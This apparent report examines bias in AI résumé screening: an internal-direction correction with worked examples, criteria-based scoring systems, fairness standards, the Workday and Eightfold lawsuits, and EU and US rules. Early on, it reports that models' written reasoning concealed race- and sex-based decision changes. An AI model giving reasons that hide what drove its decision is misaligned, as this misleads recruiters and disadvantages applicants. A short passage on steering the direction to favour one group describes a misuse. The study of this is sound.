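Karvonen and Marks also asked the commercial models to write brief reasoning before answering. This reduced the race gap to less than 4 points, but the gap rose to about 5 to 8 points when they told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

The researchers looked for the bias in the reasoning by searching for keywords and having GPT-4o review it, but neither check found any mention of race or sex as a reason. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed.

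In one case, the model screened the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". It accepted Williams, writing that her government experience was transferable and her 20 years of work made her worth interviewing. It rejected Baker because his experience was mainly in government and the military and might not put him in the top tier. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so a recruiter would have to compare the two decisions to see the bias.

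A recruiter therefore cannot rely on a model's written reasons to reveal bias, and asking for those reasons may increase the bias, according to Tan and colleagues.

### Neutralising a direction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks' remedy changes the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If race shifts these points in a consistent direction, the researchers can find that direction and remove differences along it. They do this as follows:

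1. They run the model on short invented texts about people of different races and sexes, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. They subtract one group's average from the other's. They divide each entry by its usual variation, so that a few large numbers do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They calculate how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
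4. When the model reads a new résumé, they move every internal point v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u, called the projection, is the point's position along u. The researchers apply this change at every layer, once for race and once for sex.

As an example with two numbers, suppose group A's average is (5, 4) and group B's is (1, 1), and both numbers vary equally, so the division in step 2 makes no difference. The averages differ by (4, 3), which has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). Group A's average lies at 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 along this direction and group B's lies at 1.4, so the midpoint b is 3.9.

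Now the model reads the same résumé twice, once with a name from each group.

| Name on the résumé | Internal point | Position along u | Point after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (6, 2) | 6.0 | (4.32, 0.74) |
| Group B | (2, −1) | 1.0 | (4.32, 0.74) |

The first version's position is 2.1 too high, so the change subtracts 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.68, 1.26). The two versions now have the same internal point, so any later step that uses only this point must give the same result for both.

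The change can also remove useful information. Suppose more work experience increases only the first number. The change removes the part of that increase that lies along u, leaving a difference only 60 percent as large. In a real model, the directions for race and experience may overlap much less, but any overlap could make the model worse at judging applicants.

### Results of the remedy

The table shows results for the four open models with Meta's details in the prompt. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black candidates or women, and negative gaps favour white candidates or men. General ability is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

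| Model | Race gap, before → after | Sex gap, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 75.7 → 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 73.2 → 69.5 |

The large race gaps almost disappeared, and three of the models lost little general ability. The change also reduced bias when résumés suggested race through colleges instead of names. With names removed and membership of a college's alumni network added, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points over those from two mostly white ones. After the change, the gap was 1.0 point for Mistral Small and 2.1 for Gemma-3 12B, now in favour of the mostly white colleges. The researchers had found the direction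 for race using invented texts unrelated to these colleges, so it seems to represent something more general than names.

The averages understate the bias in some individual results because biases in opposite directions partly cancel out. After the change, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another. With only 111 résumés, some of these differences could be due to chance.

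The remedy can also affect how many people get interviews. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates before the remedy, and about 67 percent of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap cannot explain why both rates rose above 59 percent. Mistral Small closed its gap almost entirely by accepting fewer Black candidates. An employer would need to check whether the model still chose suitable people, which a general knowledge test cannot show.

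This method changes an opaque model after training and does not make it inherently interpretable, because nobody can read how the model weighs the rest of the résumé. It is therefore evidence that developers can repair one fault in an opaque model without reading the whole computation, provided they know which fault to look for. The study covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes. Employers who buy access to a closed commercial model usually cannot use the method, because they cannot change the model's internal numbers.

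### Scores built from stated job criteria

A screening system can instead show how well an applicant meets each requirement. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a system that ranks matches using a weighted sum of six factors: skills, experience, location, salary, company and the similarity in meaning between the résumé and the job description. Users can change the weights and see the ranking update. A language model describes the result in words but cannot change the score. The similarity factor still comes from an opaque network. A readable factor such as location can also be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

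*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recruiters already use. It rates each applicant on eight criteria, including job title, industry experience, certifications and seniority, and shows the recruiter the ratings. A language model labelled 168,772 pairs of vacancies and résumés, and a smaller network was trained to reproduce its labels. On new vacancies, the smaller network matched the language model's labels 88.6 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have matched them 60.6 percent of the time.

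Recruiters' judgements matched the system's ratings in 888 of 927 cases, or 95.8 percent. This figure probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the recruiters had already seen the ratings and recorded judgements for only some candidates. Agreement was by far the lowest on seniority, at 71.7 percent, partly because recruiters disagree about what "senior" means.

As in a concept bottleneck model, a person can read the ratings but not how the network produced them. Another opaque network chooses about 150 candidates for each vacancy before the system rates anyone on the eight criteria. Applicants it leaves out get no readable reasons.

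Named criteria can discriminate too. One of the eight is how recently the applicant used the main skills for the job. Anyone who last used them more than three years ago gets the lowest rating, which would include a parent who spent four years caring for children. Because the criterion has a name, an employer can ask whether recent use matters for the job. Chekin and colleagues did not test the system for bias, and they warn that proxies may remain in the anonymised résumés.

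In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) did test for bias in a system with stated criteria. Two language models and two decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing text, rated résumés on the same seven criteria. A fixed formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The table shows how well the scores separated suitable from unsuitable applicants, and how much of a model's usual top five was missing from a single run on the same résumés.

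| Model | Type | AUC | Usual top five missing from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | language model | 0.647 | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language model | 0.636 | 18.3% |
| JEV | decision model | 0.632 | 2.9% |
| Laya | decision model | 0.520 | 0.0% |

Race, sex and region of origin had small effects on the average scores. The largest effect on JEV's scores was 0.37 points, and no effect on either language model's scores was statistically significant. But the language models' scores varied so much between runs that the variation could have hidden a small bias. This variation is also unfair, since an applicant can miss the shortlist because of when the employer ran the software.

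All four models did poorly at the task, with AUCs not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, and a clear formula cannot make up for poor ratings. None of these studies compared stated criteria with a single opaque score for the same applicants, so they do not show which approach is more accurate or fairer.

### Which kind of equality to aim for

Karvonen and Marks' test asks whether two people with the same résumé get the same decision. A system could pass this test and still interview one group more often, because the groups' résumés may differ. Another common standard, statistical parity, requires equal interview rates. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives its formula:

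P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

Here ŷ = 1 means the applicant is shortlisted, and z is the applicant's group. De-Arteaga and colleagues' measure is closer to a third standard, equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of being shortlisted.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. In each group, an employer interviews 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the others.

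| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people interviewed | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified people interviewed | 5 of 50 | 7 of 70 |
| Total interviewed | 45 | 31 |

This meets equal opportunity but not statistical parity. To interview 45 people from group B as well, the employer would have to add 14 interviews. Only six qualified people in that group remain, so at least eight of those interviews would go to unqualified applicants.

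The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. If the label "qualified" comes from the decisions of prejudiced managers, equal opportunity only gives equal chances to the people those managers considered qualified. The difference between the groups may also result from earlier discrimination, for example in access to training. Someone who thinks employers should help correct the effects of that discrimination has a reason to prefer equal rates. *PopResume* (2026) takes a middle position based on American law by separating differences due to job-relevant qualifications from other differences. Someone must still decide which qualifications the job needs, and readable criteria make that decision easier to question.

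Ignoring a protected characteristic also conflicts with checking for discrimination. Karvonen and Marks needed a model that represented race and sex, and texts labelled by these traits, to find the directions they neutralised. Another company removed names and any stated protected characteristics from the résumés before Chekin and colleagues received them. This protects applicants' privacy, but the developers cannot easily compare how their system rates men and women.

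Someone who knows such a direction could also misuse it. By adding a multiple of u to the model's internal numbers, instead of moving them to the midpoint, they could make the model treat every applicant as a member of one group, or make it favour that group. An employer could reduce this risk by giving an auditor who takes no part in hiring the data on race and sex and control over the correction.

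### People who follow a biased recommendation

A model's bias may persist even when, as employers often say, a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. According to the University of Washington (2025), people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones.

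HR Dive reports that when the AI was moderately biased, people's choices showed the same bias, whichever group the AI favoured. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. TechRepublic covered the experiment under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI without choosing worse candidates, which may have made them more willing to do so.

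*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found more encouraging results on a real recruitment platform. Lists of candidates compiled by human recruiters were fairer to both sexes than lists from AI alone, and more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results. These recruiters could search for candidates themselves, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants responded to recommendations. An employer might therefore get more independent judgements if recruiters assessed applicants before seeing the AI's ratings, just as people corrected the apartment model's mistakes better after making their own estimates.

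Readable criteria could help a recruiter notice that the software has misread a certificate or overlooked a previous job. They are less likely to reveal that the software treats groups differently, because a recruiter judging one applicant does not see how the software would have rated the same résumé under another name. Detecting that requires comparing results across many applications.

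## Workday, Eightfold and what the law asks of hiring software

Rejected applicants can likewise prove discrimination in an American court by comparing results across many applications. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants sued a company whose software helps employers recruit and manage staff.

### Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and got none of them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegations. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person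 had read the application. Mobley argues that the software learned from biased data and that it could infer his race and age from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995.

Workday denies the suit's claims. A spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools consider only job qualifications.

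Workday also argued that discrimination law did not cover it, because it only sells software. Lin disagreed, because the law also applies to an employer's agents. Workday's tools allegedly take part in hiring decisions by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A spreadsheet takes no part in those decisions, so its maker is not an agent even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

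Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and knowing about unequal effects is not enough. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

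### The case in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 let most of the disputed claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California law can proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A disability claim by another applicant, Jill Hughes, can also proceed. She alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a proxy for poor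 health. ITPro also lists employment gaps as a proxy. Lin dismissed two added claims that she had not authorised, one of discrimination against Asian Americans and one about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

Lawyers and reporters differ on how much the proxy ruling decided. HR Dive reports that Lin thought the new details strengthened Hughes's claim, while Maatman and colleagues write that Lin decided only that Hughes had permission to add them. Either way, Lin did not find that Workday's software uses such proxies.

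In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the group of 15,000, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Proving disparate impact without opening the model

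An applicant who alleges disparate impact has to show a significant difference between groups, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the difference. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 give a rule of thumb for the first step:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software advances 300 men and 84 women. The rates are 30 and 21 percent, so the ratio is 0.70. The software would have had to advance at least 96 women to reach 0.8.

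Courts also consider whether the difference could be due to chance, and the two tests can disagree.

| Applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 400 women | 30%, 21% | 0.70 | No |
| 10 men, 10 women | 30%, 20% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 100,000 men, 100,000 women | 30%, 29% | 0.97 | No |

The rule of thumb is also lenient. In Karvonen and Marks' test, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates with the same résumés. The ratio of those rates is 0.81, which passes.

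These calculations do not require access to the model's weights. Neither does the second step, because Lin accepted the use of the screening tools as a specific practice. American law also allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. A claim therefore does not fail just because the model is opaque.

Applicants need to know who applied, which group each person belongs to, whom the software scored and who advanced, but these facts have been hard to get in the Workday case. In May 2026 a magistrate judge declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controls the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday instead. The same ruling allowed Workday to withhold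 data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had to provide reports on the make-up of its own workforce.

Workday now says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data do not record it. That is a serious gap in a case where more than 15,000 people allege age discrimination, though graduation years might be a rough substitute.

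The third step, causation, may be even harder. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that rejection alone proves little, but reports from people who were mostly turned down cannot show whether the features changed the selection rates. If the impact ratio were 0.70 at employers that used a feature and 0.90 at similar employers that did not, the feature would be a likely cause of the low ratio, whereas if both ratios were 0.70, something else would probably be the cause.

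The federal government is unlikely to gather this evidence for applicants, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. Private suits can continue, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* explains.

### Where a readable model would matter

An employer can still win after applicants show a disparate impact. In race and sex cases, it must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can then respond by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparate impact. A readable model could help with both arguments.

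Suppose the software in the example gives points for certificates, experience and recent use of the main skills. The last criterion resembles one in Chekin and colleagues' system that could count against a parent returning to work. With a readable model, the employer has to justify using that criterion for this job, and the women who applied can ask why a skill used four years ago should count for less. An employer with an opaque model could instead show that its overall score predicts job performance. That might satisfy a court, but it wouldn't show which parts of the score are useful.

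The women could also test an alternative by removing the points for recent use and recalculating the scores. If the software then advanced 300 men and 104 women, the women's rate would rise to 26 percent and the impact ratio to 0.87. They would still have to show that the new ranking identified good employees about as well as the original.

Semenova and colleagues' work on noisy data gives some reason to expect that fairer alternatives exist, since many models can often make predictions about people with similar accuracy. A developer can search for a fairer model whether or not the models are readable. If the model is opaque, applicants would usually need access to it to do the same, and the Workday case shows how hard it can be to get that access.

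Some technical fixes are not lawful alternatives. In the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues narrowed the gap between men and women by adjusting the model separately for each sex. An American employer probably could not do this with hiring scores, because federal law forbids adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex.

Readability would matter less for the age discrimination claim, which most people in the Workday case have joined. Under the federal age law, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Applicants cannot defeat that defence just by finding a less discriminatory alternative, but they could still use a readable model to argue that a factor such as graduation year is not reasonable.

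### Applicant scores as consumer reports

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for its rules on credit records, so they don't have to prove discrimination. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they claim that Eightfold secretly compiles profiles of applicants and scores their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They argue that these profiles and scores are consumer reports under the act.

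If they are right, employers using the software must tell applicants about the report and get their permission. Applicants must also be able to see, dispute and correct the information before being rejected, as National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) explains. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One such violation for each of 10,000 applicants would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

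Eightfold denies the allegations. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* (Jacobs), its spokesperson says that the software uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media. Eightfold might also argue that it does not meet the legal definition of a reporting agency because it does not assemble information for the purpose of supplying consumer reports. The federal consumer finance regulator supported the applicants' general view in 2024 but later withdrew its guidance. The courts had still not settled the question in October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed the case among those testing the limits of the law.

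A victory would help applicants correct facts more than it would help them understand the model. Someone whose profile showed two years of experience instead of 12 could have that corrected, but couldn't demand to know how many points a year of experience was worth. The Act lets reporting agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they show a consumer, although an employer has to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

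### European duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Besides the separate ban on inferring emotions, it sets several requirements for such systems:

- Developers must examine their data for bias, test the system and state how accurate it is.
- Employers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
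- The people who oversee the system must understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override it.
- Employers must tell candidates that they are using it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when an employer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments to the Act did not postpone this article, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so candidates may be unable to use the right before December 2027.

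Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear and concise account of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result.

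Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a job applicant could be told that they would have reached the shortlist with two more years of experience. A developer can produce this kind of statement for an opaque model, but it is easier to check if the model is readable. An employer that published only the readable model's formula might still break the law.

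Such an explanation can help an applicant decide what to contest, but Günther and colleagues' results suggest it may not reveal discrimination between groups.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But a vendor cannot always avoid it by leaving the final decision to the employer. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. A hiring score could qualify if recruiters almost always follow it.

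### New York City and Colorado

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. Within the year before an employer uses the tool, an auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool considers.

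The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require figures for age or disability, which are central to the Workday case. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak, however. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

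Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Employers would also have had to assess the effects of their systems. The state postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants when software materially influences a decision. After a rejection, they will have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. Applicants will also be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

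None of these rules requires an inherently interpretable model.

| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation for the applicant | Test of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact law | No | No | In effect, if someone sues |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | No | No, but access to the report | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but usable output | Yes | Yes, by the developer |
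| GDPR | No | Yes, for automated decisions | No |
| New York City's audit law | No | No, but notice of what the tool considers | Yes, with no pass mark |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | No | Yes, after a rejection | No |

The tests and the explanations serve different people. New York's audit could show that a tool advances few Black women, but it would not help one of them learn why an employer rejected her. A GDPR explanation could help her learn why, but it would not show how other Black women had fared.

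### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that explaining their models would give away trade secrets. That is some reason not to publish a readable model, because a competitor could copy a short scorecard in minutes. It is a much weaker reason not to build one, because a company can keep a readable model secret and still use it to find faults, or show it to an auditor or a court under a duty of confidentiality.

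The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Austria could not have a general rule refusing access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

Lawyers' confidentiality can also keep evidence from applicants, as trade secrecy does. Workday could withhold its bias-test data on this ground, and Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their tests so that they can do the same. A readable model would not change that. New York's law partly avoids the problem by requiring employers to publish audit results.

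Another objection is that applicants who know the criteria will game them. Rudin replies that this is usually a sign of a badly designed system, because meeting good criteria should require real improvement. Amazon's tool favoured the verb "executed", which was never a good reason to hire anyone. If Amazon had published that criterion, applicants would have just added the word. An applicant who learns that a job requires a welding certificate has to earn one, and the employer can check it.

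Rudin's reply works less well for skills that are hard to verify. Anyone can claim "five years of project management", and an employer with thousands of applicants cannot check every claim. Keeping the criteria secret gives only limited protection, because people who apply often, or pay a coach who has seen many results, can work out what succeeds. An employer could publish which skills matter, keep the exact weights private, and check shortlisted applicants' claims.
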